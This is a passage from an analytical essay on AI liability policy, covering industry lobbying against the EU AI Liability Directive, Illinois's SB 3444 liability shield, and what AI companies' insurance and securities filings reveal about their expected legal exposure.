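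The claim about the burden of proof was exaggerated. A company would have had to disprove the causal link only after the claimant had established fault and shown that the link was reasonably likely. A court could have presumed fault itself only if the company had disobeyed a disclosure order.

Later opponents wanted the whole proposal withdrawn. Insurance Europe (2024) made this request on October 31, 2024. Five days later, DIGITALEUROPE's *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) called the proposal "simply not needed" because the revised Product Liability Directive covered AI. Twelve associations repeated that argument on January 29, 2025, in *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). The signatories included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, several technology associations, MedTech Europe, and associations of drug and appliance makers.

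Consumer groups thought the proposal was too weak. The Irish Times' *Consumer body seeks stronger liability rules for AI* (2022) reports that the European consumer organization BEUC saw some progress but expected that winning compensation would remain practically impossible. vzbv's *Position Paper On AI Liability* (2022), from the German federation of consumer organizations, called strict liability "urgently needed". AK Europa's *New AI liability proposal doesn’t look promising*, from Austria's chamber of labour, described the rules as "a protection programme for developers and users of AI systems", because victims still had too much to prove.

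Consumer groups wanted a stronger law and companies wanted a weaker one, so both had reasons to exaggerate. But if the consumer groups were even roughly right, companies had little at stake in the directive.

In the table, a dash means that the point does not appear in the document.

| Who and when | Weak or abusive claims | Disclosure | Presumption | Overlap with other laws | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
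| MedTech Europe, November 2022 | Fears constant "unnecessary litigation" | Excessive and one-sided | Reverses the burden of proof | Duplicates procedures in the revised Product Liability Directive | Move the rules into other laws |
| BusinessEurope, April 2023 | Fears litigation funders and mass claims | Fears "fishing expeditions" | Should apply only to high-risk AI | Wants strict liability limited to high-risk AI at most | Narrow the directive |
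| Insurance Europe, October 2024 | Fears "abusive litigation" | Threshold too vague | Heavy burden on defendants | Strong objection | Withdraw it |
| DIGITALEUROPE, November 2024 | – | – | – | Main objection | Withdraw it |
| Twelve associations, January 2025 | – | – | – | Main objection | Withdraw it |

### Whether the revised law made this one unnecessary

The argument about overlap became prominent after the revised Product Liability Directive became law, but the opposition began earlier. DIGITALEUROPE (2022) had already said in September 2022 that there was too little evidence to justify specific obligations for AI, and that existing liability rules could handle it. The revised law was then only a proposal, so its adoption can't have been the original reason for DIGITALEUROPE's opposition. In 2024 the association added that the "easiest burden to remove is one yet to be put in place",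 which suggests that it focused on the AI Liability Directive because that directive could still be stopped.

BusinessEurope had argued almost the reverse in 2023, when it proposed leaving systems that keep learning after deployment to the AI Act and the fault-based AI Liability Directive, outside strict product liability. Business groups therefore used the proposed directive to argue against strict liability for AI before using strict liability to argue against the directive, although BusinessEurope itself did not sign the January 2025 letter.

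The two directives overlapped for physical injuries. If a defective AI system injures a patient, the patient can claim under the revised Product Liability Directive without proving fault, and would rarely need the weaker help of the AI Liability Directive. But the rejected job applicant lost only money, so the revised law gives her nothing. It also gives nothing to the person in BEUC's *Proposal for an AI Liability Directive* (2023) whose insurance application an AI rejects because of biased data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

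The revised law also applies only to manufacturers and other suppliers of a product, while the withdrawn proposal covered anyone at fault, including a business that used an AI system carelessly. The associations' claim was therefore true for many injuries but not for most financial losses or discrimination.

Lobbying against this directive is weak evidence about whether liability for catastrophes would deter frontier developers. If the associations were right, the proposal would have added little liability, so their opposition doesn't show that they feared it. Otherwise, much of the extra liability would have fallen on businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, such as employers, banks and insurers. Frontier developers would have faced some of it too, but the disasters at issue in SB 1047 mostly involve deaths and injuries, which the revised law covers, though it doesn't cover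 damage to commercial property such as a utility's power station.

### Weak claims and the cost of disclosure

Fear of nuisance suits is a more plausible motive for opposing the directive than for opposing California's SB 1047, under which only the Attorney General could have sued. The directive would have helped many private claimants and people acting for groups of victims. Three of the associations explicitly complained about unnecessary or abusive lawsuits.

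The disclosure rule could have made weak claims worth settling. If finding, checking and handing over its records would cost a developer €30,000, it would rather pay a claimant €20,000 to settle, even if its training data was excellent. BusinessEurope objected that, under the similar rule in the Product Liability Directive, claimants could obtain evidence and then drop the case.

But the Commission expected disclosure to reduce unnecessary lawsuits, because people could learn early that they had no case or had blamed the wrong company. Before a court could order disclosure, a claimant had to show that the claim was plausible and ask the company for the evidence. Companies were also meant to disclose records that the AI Act already required them to keep, which should have lowered the cost. The presumption of a causal link would have done little to help a weak claim against a careful company,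 because the claimant had to establish fault first.

MedTech Europe made a better criticism, that only defendants had to disclose evidence. This matters because, in Bebchuk's model, the remedy for nuisance suits is to give the defendant better information, and the directive would have given better information only to claimants.

BusinessEurope asked for safeguards against weak claims, including more judicial control and limits on litigation funding. But it also wanted to remove the presumption for all AI that was not high-risk, and it opposed liability for standalone software in the Product Liability Directive. Those changes would have blocked strong claims as well as weak ones, which suggests that weak claims were not its only concern.

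Insurance Europe's *Key messages on AILD* suggested tighter conditions for disclosure only in case the Commission kept the proposal. It also opposed compulsory insurance, partly because insured companies might take too few precautions. The twelve associations did not mention weak claims in their letter, and no safeguard would have satisfied them. Concern about weak claims therefore explains some of the early objections better than it explains the final campaign.

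### From the first doubts to withdrawal

Companies probably influenced the proposal most before the Commission published it. In a consultation that ended in January 2022, most business respondents called strict liability disproportionate, and businesses also warned against shifting the whole burden of proof. The Commission responded by choosing rebuttable presumptions, which it described as the "least interventionist tool". The directive that the associations later opposed therefore already left out strict liability, the option companies disliked most.

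Legislators then set the proposal aside until they had finished the AI Act. When talks resumed in 2024, several governments were doubtful. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) draws on press reports to describe France as the leading opponent. France said in October that the proposal "does not seem justified". Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations, while Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden supported the aims but found the text too complex.

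Disclosure caused the most argument, partly because Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure before a lawsuit. This legal difficulty was real but could be overcome, since the same governments now have to introduce disclosure under the revised Product Liability Directive. Belgium has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing law.

Governments and companies also shared some arguments. Czechia pointed out, as BusinessEurope had in 2023, that no court cases showed a need for the law. Czech officials may have got this point from lobbyists, but they could also have found it in the Commission's own impact assessment. DIGITALEUROPE said in November that it supported the "many member states" with doubts, so at least some of the lobbying reinforced opposition that already existed.

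In its 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive* (2025) dates the programme's publication to the evening of February 11. US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation at the AI summit in Paris that day, though some accounts imply he spoke the day before.

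The Commission's prediction was plausible but untested. Governments were still discussing the details of disclosure and the presumption in November, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024). Poland, which chaired the talks in the first half of 2025, wanted to continue. Blocking a law of this kind requires either 13 of the 27 governments or at least four that represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Belgium, Czechia and Austria represent about 22 percent, so they could not have blocked the directive alone, though other governments may have had doubts too.

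Parliament was divided. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the directive, had published a timetable running into 2026 three weeks before the announcement. In a LinkedIn post, he accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". The post disappeared within a day, and Nannini assumes that Voss's party leaders pressed him to remove it. In April, Voss and the Socialist Brando Benifei reminded the Commission that negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that this directive would cover them.

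Civil society groups also protested. In their *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), they conceded that the proposal needed improvement but asked the Commission to start work immediately on new AI liability rules. Euronews (2025) names BEUC, Article 19 and Mozilla among the signatories.

Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports that Parliament's internal market committee voted 32 to 15 on May 20 to reject the directive. The committee had only an advisory role, and it called on the legal affairs committee, where Voss was leading the work, to propose rejection. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

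Vance's speech can hardly explain the announcement, because the Commission published its work programme the same evening. American pressure may still have had some influence, since the Commission had known for weeks that the new US administration disliked European technology rules. But the doubts of France and other governments were on record before Donald Trump returned to office, and Verfassungsblog also concludes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

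The industry letter came only 13 days before the announcement. It cited the Draghi report, a 2024 study of Europe's weak competitiveness, and the Commission's own promises to simplify regulation, so the Commission already had reasons to do what the associations asked. Their lobbying probably made withdrawal easier, but governments' doubts about the directive and the simplification agenda could have led to withdrawal without it.

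The dispute reopened in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. One Green member told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" Trump, and the center-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A new proposal covering only harms that the revised Product Liability Directive leaves out would better test industry's motives, because associations could no longer object that it duplicated that law.

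### Who should have wanted the directive

Nannini argues that withdrawing the directive favors large companies from outside the EU. A company selling AI across Europe still faces 27 national systems of proof and disclosure for claims outside the revised law. A large American developer can hire lawyers in each country, spread the cost over more sales, and choose which countries to enter first, while a European startup has fewer options. If Nannini is right, large American companies had a reason to oppose the directive because its absence would burden their rivals, and we would expect European startups to have lobbied to save it.

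Some of the evidence fits. In the Commission's consultation, support for common rules easing the burden of proof was strongest among smaller businesses. Several of the associations behind the January letter had large American technology companies as members, and the associations defended the contracts that "allocate responsibilities along complex supply chains". Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* presents the opposing view, that large technology companies pass risk down to smaller firms, which face a disproportionate share of claims.

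But European industry opposed the directive too. Orgalim, which represents European technology industries, signed the January letter, as did Czech and Polish business federations. BusinessEurope warned that disclosure would be especially expensive for small firms. These associations may speak mainly for their larger members, but their opposition is hard to explain if common rules were clearly good for European companies.

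The directive would also have reduced fragmentation too little to support Nannini's argument. Countries could have kept rules that were more generous to claimants, and each would still have had its own law on fault and damages. BusinessEurope complained about this and wanted a single standard. Verfassungsblog likewise expected that companies would still need national experts, and concluded that withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses.

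Nannini's figures are weaker still. One study the paper cites found that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, cut profits by 8.1 percent on average and by 8.5 percent at small firms. Because the GDPR is largely a common set of rules, the study mostly measures the cost of having EU regulation rather than of lacking it.

The Commission had predicted that the directive would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, mainly by reducing legal uncertainty. European associations nevertheless asked the Commission to withdraw it, so they either doubted the estimate or expected claims and disclosure orders to cost their members more than common rules would save.

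## What requests for legal protection reveal

A company that asks for a liability shield wants relief from a cost that existing law may already impose, while one that opposes a bill wants to avoid a new cost. The company seeking a shield often has to accept a duty in return, and the cost of complying with that duty shows roughly how much it wants the protection.

Suppose a legislature offers developers immunity from damages if they take on a duty that costs *c*. A developer will accept only if immunity is worth at least *c* to it. If the duty is outside audits costing $12 million a year, a developer that accepts must value immunity at that much or more. If the duty is to publish two documents that cost $200,000 a year to write, we learn only that immunity is worth at least $200,000 a year. A developer that expected to pay $300,000 a year in damages would agree to publish the documents, and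 so would one that expected to pay $300 million.

A company's request for legal immunity is in one way better evidence of concern about liability than a letter against SB 1047, because a company could have opposed that bill over its provisions on audits or a state board. The request also suggests that the company thinks existing law might make it pay damages, since it would gain nothing from immunity if it were certain nobody could sue it.

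But *c* includes only new costs, so a developer that already pays for the audits gives up nothing by promising to continue them. The bill may also benefit the company in other ways. If the developer in the example expected uniform rules to save it $150,000 a year, its agreement to publish the documents would show only that it valued immunity at $50,000 or more.

Even a high price would show only how much a company has at stake, not whether liability makes it more careful. Companies B and C from the earlier example would both value immunity from strict liability at $15 million a year, but only B would drop a safeguard if it were immune.

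### The shield in Illinois's SB 3444

State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois on February 4, 2026. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by the model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website.

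PPC Land (2026) reports that the bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing to train.

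Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that carelessly skipped a test all its competitors run might be negligent without being reckless, and SB 3444 would have protected it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as saying the bill set the bar "very low" because intent would be so hard to prove. Lior added that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind.

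Under the thresholds, a developer whose carelessness led to $900 million of property damage could still have owed the full amount, but at $1 billion it would have owed nothing. Developers would still have had some incentive to take care, because many of the safeguards that prevent a $1 billion accident also prevent a $900 million one.

The shield also would not have covered the lawsuits that families had already filed against OpenAI over suicides, or a cyberattack that a human directed. A company that mainly feared nuisance suits would have asked for something else, because a shield that starts at 100 casualties or $1 billion leaves nearly all everyday claims in place.

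In return, developers had to do very little. The protocol had to cover topics like testing, risk thresholds, outside assessments, the security of unreleased models and monitoring after release. The transparency report had to identify the model and summarize its safety assessment. Developers could redact both documents to protect trade secrets. California's SB 53 already required similar documents, and more, from the largest developers.

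| | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol | Duty | Condition of the shield |
| Publish a report on each new model | Duty | Condition of the shield, with an exception for models much like earlier ones |
| Carry out the protocol | Duty | Not a condition |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Duty | Not a condition |
| Protection from damages | None | Yes, for critical harms, unless the developer was reckless or meant to cause them |

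Developers had been publishing much of this before California required it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and it named OpenAI among those with similar approaches. Developers could also qualify under SB 3444 by complying with a similar law in another state, agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements, or making a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to the last two.

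The bill may therefore have required no more of OpenAI than a few extra weeks of a lawyer's time. Gabriel Weil told Munis that developers would get "near total protection from liability" for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. That makes the bill a bad deal for the public. It also makes OpenAI's support a poor measure of how much the company feared damages, because almost any expected liability would have made the shield attractive.

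### OpenAI's support and its reversal

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill. By PPC Land's account, she argued for federal regulation, warned against a patchwork of state requirements, and said state laws could be useful if they led toward a federal system. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said in April that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. PPC Land quotes neither of them defending the shield.

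Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the shield "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Refusing immunity that required little in return is more informative than accepting it, because a company needs some reason to refuse. Anthropic may have wanted its rivals to remain liable, or it may have thought supporting the shield would damage its reputation for safety. But few people expected the bill to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it.

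Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, the bill that became SB 315. Munis reports that SB 3261 would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This provision too might have cost Anthropic less than its rivals, because the company does not allow users under 18.

OpenAI changed its position in May. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped coordinate safety rules. OpenAI had been "silent" on the safe harbor, she said, and some people took that as an endorsement. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, the last action the Illinois General Assembly lists.

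OpenAI's role in the bill makes this account hard to believe, though its quoted remarks are consistent with it. The shield was the bill's central provision, and Transformer reports that Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". A company that helps to start a bill probably has an opinion on its main provision. But Cunningham had a reason to share responsibility for an unpopular proposal. By mid-April he was saying it was "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping liability relief.

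OpenAI may have dropped the shield because supporting it had become embarrassing. Asking for immunity hurts a company's reputation immediately, but the company gains immunity only if the bill passes. Suppose immunity was worth $50 million to OpenAI, and its support raised the bill's chance of passing by two percentage points. That support was then worth $1 million, so OpenAI should have dropped the shield once it expected the criticism to cost more than that. If its support had raised the chance by 40 points, it would have been worth $20 million, which would have justified accepting much more bad publicity.

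The real figures are unknown, but they were probably closer to the first case. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said the bill had a slim chance of passing and that 90 percent of the Illinois residents his group polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The reversal is therefore equally consistent with OpenAI valuing immunity highly or hardly caring about it.

Observers should be cautious about companies that have never asked for a liability shield. If public criticism can make OpenAI disown a shield clause within weeks, other companies may want the same protection and keep quiet about it. OpenAI also didn't embrace liability when it gave up the shield, since SB 315, which it endorsed instead, does not make developers pay victims.

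### Other shields and what they would cost

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documentation about how its model was built, how it performs and what instructions govern it. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and the professional would remain responsible to the client.

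Developers that already publish such documents would have to do little more to get this protection, so their support for it would reveal little. The RISE Act would probably weaken deterrence less than SB 3444 would. A doctor who has to pay for an AI tool's mistakes has a reason to choose a more reliable tool, which gives its developer a reason to improve it. Victims of a biological weapon have no such influence over the company whose model helped make it.

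California's SB 813 would let the state designate private organizations to certify AI models, and owners of certified models would receive broad protection from claims for personal injury and property damage. Material Tech's *Who’s liable for AI harms* objects that this would remove companies' main incentive to be careful and leave a heavy burden on the certifiers.

Dean Ball, the early critic of SB 1047, has proposed a narrower exchange. Developers could opt in to oversight by government-licensed private bodies, and those that met the bodies' standards would gain protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, the liability Ball worried about in the SB 1047 debate. Ball would keep tort law for AI. His separate proposal for a federal law, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would recognize that the common law applies to AI systems in a way it has not applied to internet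 services, which have a liability shield of their own under Section 230, a 1996 federal law.

Certification could make a developer's choice much more informative. If certification cost $10 million a year in fees and new safeguards, a developer that signed up would show that it valued the immunity at $10 million a year or more. The certifier could also require the safeguards that liability would otherwise encourage. However, if developers choose and pay their own certifiers, the certifiers may compete by demanding less. Developers would then spend less to get immunity and take less care.

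Congress could also protect developers by preempting, or overriding, state law. Most tort law is state law, so a federal statute could remove victims' claims without mentioning immunity. The effect depends on the statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked many state claims over medical devices that federal regulators had approved. But in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it allowed punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, even though the federal government controlled nuclear safety.

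Members of Congress have argued mostly about whether to override state AI statutes. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports that the Senate defeated a moratorium on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of preemption then had to offer more in return for it. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic told lawmakers not to block state rules unless Congress passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks.

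In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws while giving developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The negotiators had not published a text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the override covered tort claims and only federal officials could enforce the new duty, victims would lose their right to damages. If victims could sue under the new duty, the bill might strengthen liability.

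| Proposal | Claims it would block | What the developer would give in return | What its acceptance would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Catastrophes, unless the developer was reckless or meant to cause them | Two published documents | Almost nothing |
| RISE Act | Errors in tools that professionals use for clients | Published documentation | Little, if the developer already publishes it |
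| SB 813 | Injury and property damage from certified models | Private certification | That immunity is worth at least the cost of certification |
| Ball's private certification | Harm from users' misuse | Private certification | The same, but only for misuse claims |
| Preemption of tort claims | Whichever state claims Congress overrides | Any federal duties in the same law | Little about tort claims if the law also removes state audits and reports |

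### The case that liability deters too much

Supporters of legal shields argue that liability can stop companies from releasing products whose benefits exceed their harms. A liable developer pays for the harm its model causes but collects only part of the benefit, especially if it gives the model away.

Suppose a free model would be worth $50 million to the public, earn its developer $2 million from related services, and cause $5 million of expected harm. The public would be better off with the model, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $3 million by releasing it. The developer would therefore keep the model private unless a liability shield made release worthwhile.

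The effect of a liability shield depends heavily on its conditions. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would cut a model's expected harm from $5 million to $2 million. If the shield requires only published documents, the developer would release the model without the safeguard and keep its $2 million profit. If the shield requires the safeguard, the developer would still release the model, because it would earn $1 million, and the public would avoid $3 million of expected harm.

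Ordinary negligence law would produce the same result if courts judged accurately. The case for replacing negligence with a shield therefore depends largely on courts making mistakes. For example, a developer that feared an ambitious prosecutor like the one Ball describes might withhold a useful model even though it had taken every reasonable precaution. But SB 3444 would have gone much further than correcting such mistakes, because it would have protected careless developers as well as careful ones.

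Some supporters of legal protection appeal to fairness as well as incentives. A model bill in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* would presume that users are responsible for their own actions, although a claimant could rebut the presumption. This is reasonable when a user writes a defamatory letter with a chatbot, but it works less well for a terrorist, who can't compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack and won't be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. The developer may be the only party able both to pay damages and to prevent the attack.

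Supporters of shielding AI companies from liability for catastrophes sometimes point to nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act makes companies fund shared insurance pools. PPC Land reports that Weil objected to applying that model to AI because scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear disasters but have no comparable agreement about AI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI preferred requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out the risks.

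Anyone who argues that liability deters too much accepts that it does deter. This supports the last of the four premises, that expecting to pay would change what a company does. But companies seeking immunity have the same reason to exaggerate as SB 1047's opponents had. In Illinois, OpenAI did not rely heavily on this argument and talked mostly about inconsistent state rules.

### What Bessent meant by a liability shield

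On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In a CNBC interview the following week, quoted in Pringle (2026), *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, he said that AI labs had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and, "last week", had still asked the government for "a liability shield".

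Bessent was probably referring to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On September 12 Amodei called for the leading labs to slow down together and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law so they could discuss safety standards. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) connects Bessent's testimony to this request. Wright also mentions SB 3444, but that was a state bill, and OpenAI had disowned the bill's liability shield four months earlier.

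If Bessent did mean the waiver, he misdescribed it. Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, and the waiver would have protected companies from claims that their safety talks were collusion. Someone injured by a model could still have sued its developer. Bessent also combined the views of different people, as Wiener had in 2024. The 10 percent figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had called the risk low and put it at no more than 10 percent.

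Not all the labs wanted the antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company did not currently think one was necessary, and OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Amodei's request suggests that fear of antitrust liability was deterring some conversations between labs, but it clearly had not prevented all of them.

Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think that existing liability law works better than new regulation, according to Sina's *特朗普拟以法律责任约束AI行业，失控模型谁担责成焦点* (2026), which republished a Businessweek item. Their position gives a company that wants to avoid licensing or compulsory testing a reason to praise liability as the alternative. Such praise would show only that the company expected liability to cost less than regulation, and it might still expect liability to be expensive.

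### Liability in Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

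These thresholds resemble those in Illinois's SB 3444, but a harm above the threshold in that bill would have triggered immunity, whereas a risk above the threshold in Anthropic's draft would let the government intervene. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the threshold did not absolve companies of liability and that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this defense while criticizing the rest of the bill at length.

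By Cimino's account, then, victims could still sue for damages. The draft was more restrictive about stopping a dangerous model before it hurt anyone. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Federal courts would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require them to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Anthropic has since promised to revise the preemption language.

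Anthropic took much the same position on SB 1047 in 2024, when it accepted liability for damages after a catastrophe but opposed enforcement before one. The leaked draft is somewhat better evidence of its preferences than its public letters, because a company can ask for more in confidence. In the draft, Anthropic proposed limits on the government's power to block models and, by its own account, no changes to liability. It may have decided that a liability shield had no chance in Congress, but it may also expect liability to cost it much less than an order to withdraw its best model.

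## Checking lobbying against insurance, securities filings and contracts

A company that exaggerates in a letter to a legislator usually faces no penalty. But if it buys too little insurance, it has to cover the shortfall itself, and if it misleads investors, they may sue. AI companies' insurance purchases and statements to investors are therefore a useful check on what they told legislators about liability.

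### Insurance and self-insurance

A developer that expects to pay large damages should want a lot of insurance, or should set money aside if insurers won't sell it enough. But a judgment-proof developer has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that one of the sources put the figure much lower, and that all of them thought the cover fell far short of OpenAI's possible losses. The pending claims included copyright suits and a suit by the family of a teenager who died by suicide, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

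Whether $300 million is a lot depends on the size of the harm. If seven families each proved $3 million in losses, as in the earlier example, $300 million would cover their losses fourteen times over. It would cover only a fifth of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement like the one Anthropic agreed to, and less than a thousandth of the losses from a $500 billion catastrophe.

OpenAI may have wanted more cover than it could get. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, which arranged the policy, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model providers. The size of the policy is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI expected to pay.

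AI companies can self-insure even when insurers won't sell them the coverage they need. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had discussed a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to cover its own risks. Anthropic has had to pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement itself because its insurance did not fully cover it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

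A company with a captive insurer still bears its own losses, so it has as much reason to prevent them as it would without insurance, but no outside insurer checks its safeguards. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks and would not let developers meet the requirement with a captive that insures only its owner.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers lose money if they misjudge liability, so their decisions are a second check on lobbying claims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a broad retreat. It reports that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. A standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026 for commercial general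 liability insurance, which businesses buy against claims for injury and property damage.

Insurers would have little reason to exclude AI if they thought courts would hardly ever hold anyone liable for it, but they may not expect strong claims either. Liability insurers often pay to defend even weak suits, and the insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. That wording would spare it the cost of defending a customer against a baseless allegation, so it fits the nuisance explanation too.

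Insurers may also not know what to charge. CSIS says they can't see how their customers use AI, and that known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada, over a chatbot, to $1.5 billion for Anthropic. Some insurers only want the option to exclude AI claims later. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Most of these exclusions also affect businesses that use AI, so they are weak evidence of what frontier developers expect.

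For now, many older insurance policies may cover AI without mentioning it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent coverage" and finds most of it in cyber, professional and general liability policies. The table shows which policies might cover which claims.

| Claim | Policy that might respond | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| An AI product injures someone or damages property | General or product liability | New AI exclusions |
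| An AI agent's mistake costs a client money | Professional liability | Exclusions, or low limits for AI losses |
| An AI system exposes private data | Cyber | Low limits for AI losses |
| A developer infringes copyright | Intellectual property cover, if the developer has it | Claims can exceed the limit |
| A model contributes to a biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure | No established policy | Losses could exceed what insurers can pay |

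Trout and colleagues think that insurers, if they cooperate, could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. For catastrophes, they expect the industry to need new institutions, such as a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) for frontier developers, or government support. Several of them work for insurers or for a company that specializes in AI insurance, so they have a commercial reason for optimism. Their doubts about catastrophe cover are more convincing because they go against that interest.

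### Warnings to investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement called an S-1, which includes a list of risks. Wang (2026) explains that securities law requires these warnings and that they also shield companies from later liability. Because a company can be sued for omitting a risk that later materializes and loses little by listing one that doesn't, companies warn about almost everything. A general warning is therefore weak evidence of what they expect.

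Money set aside for lawsuits, called a reserve, is more informative than a warning. Under American accounting rules, a company records a loss from a lawsuit when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If a developer expected to pay for a particular harm soon, we would expect its filings to show a reserve as well as a warning.

SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, published its S-1 filing that May. The filing warned that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of xAI's chatbot, Grok, posed "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (Satter, Wang and Dastin, 2026). The warning names particular features and concerns complaints people had already made, so it is more than boilerplate. The article also quotes SpaceX's warning that official inquiries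 could cost it access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past".

SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses by December 2025. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that some of those losses could come from complaints about Grok's sexualized images. The total covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much SpaceX expected to pay over Grok. SpaceX expected lawsuits but was still offering both modes when it filed, although it may have restricted what they could produce.

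Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told investors that a catastrophic incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

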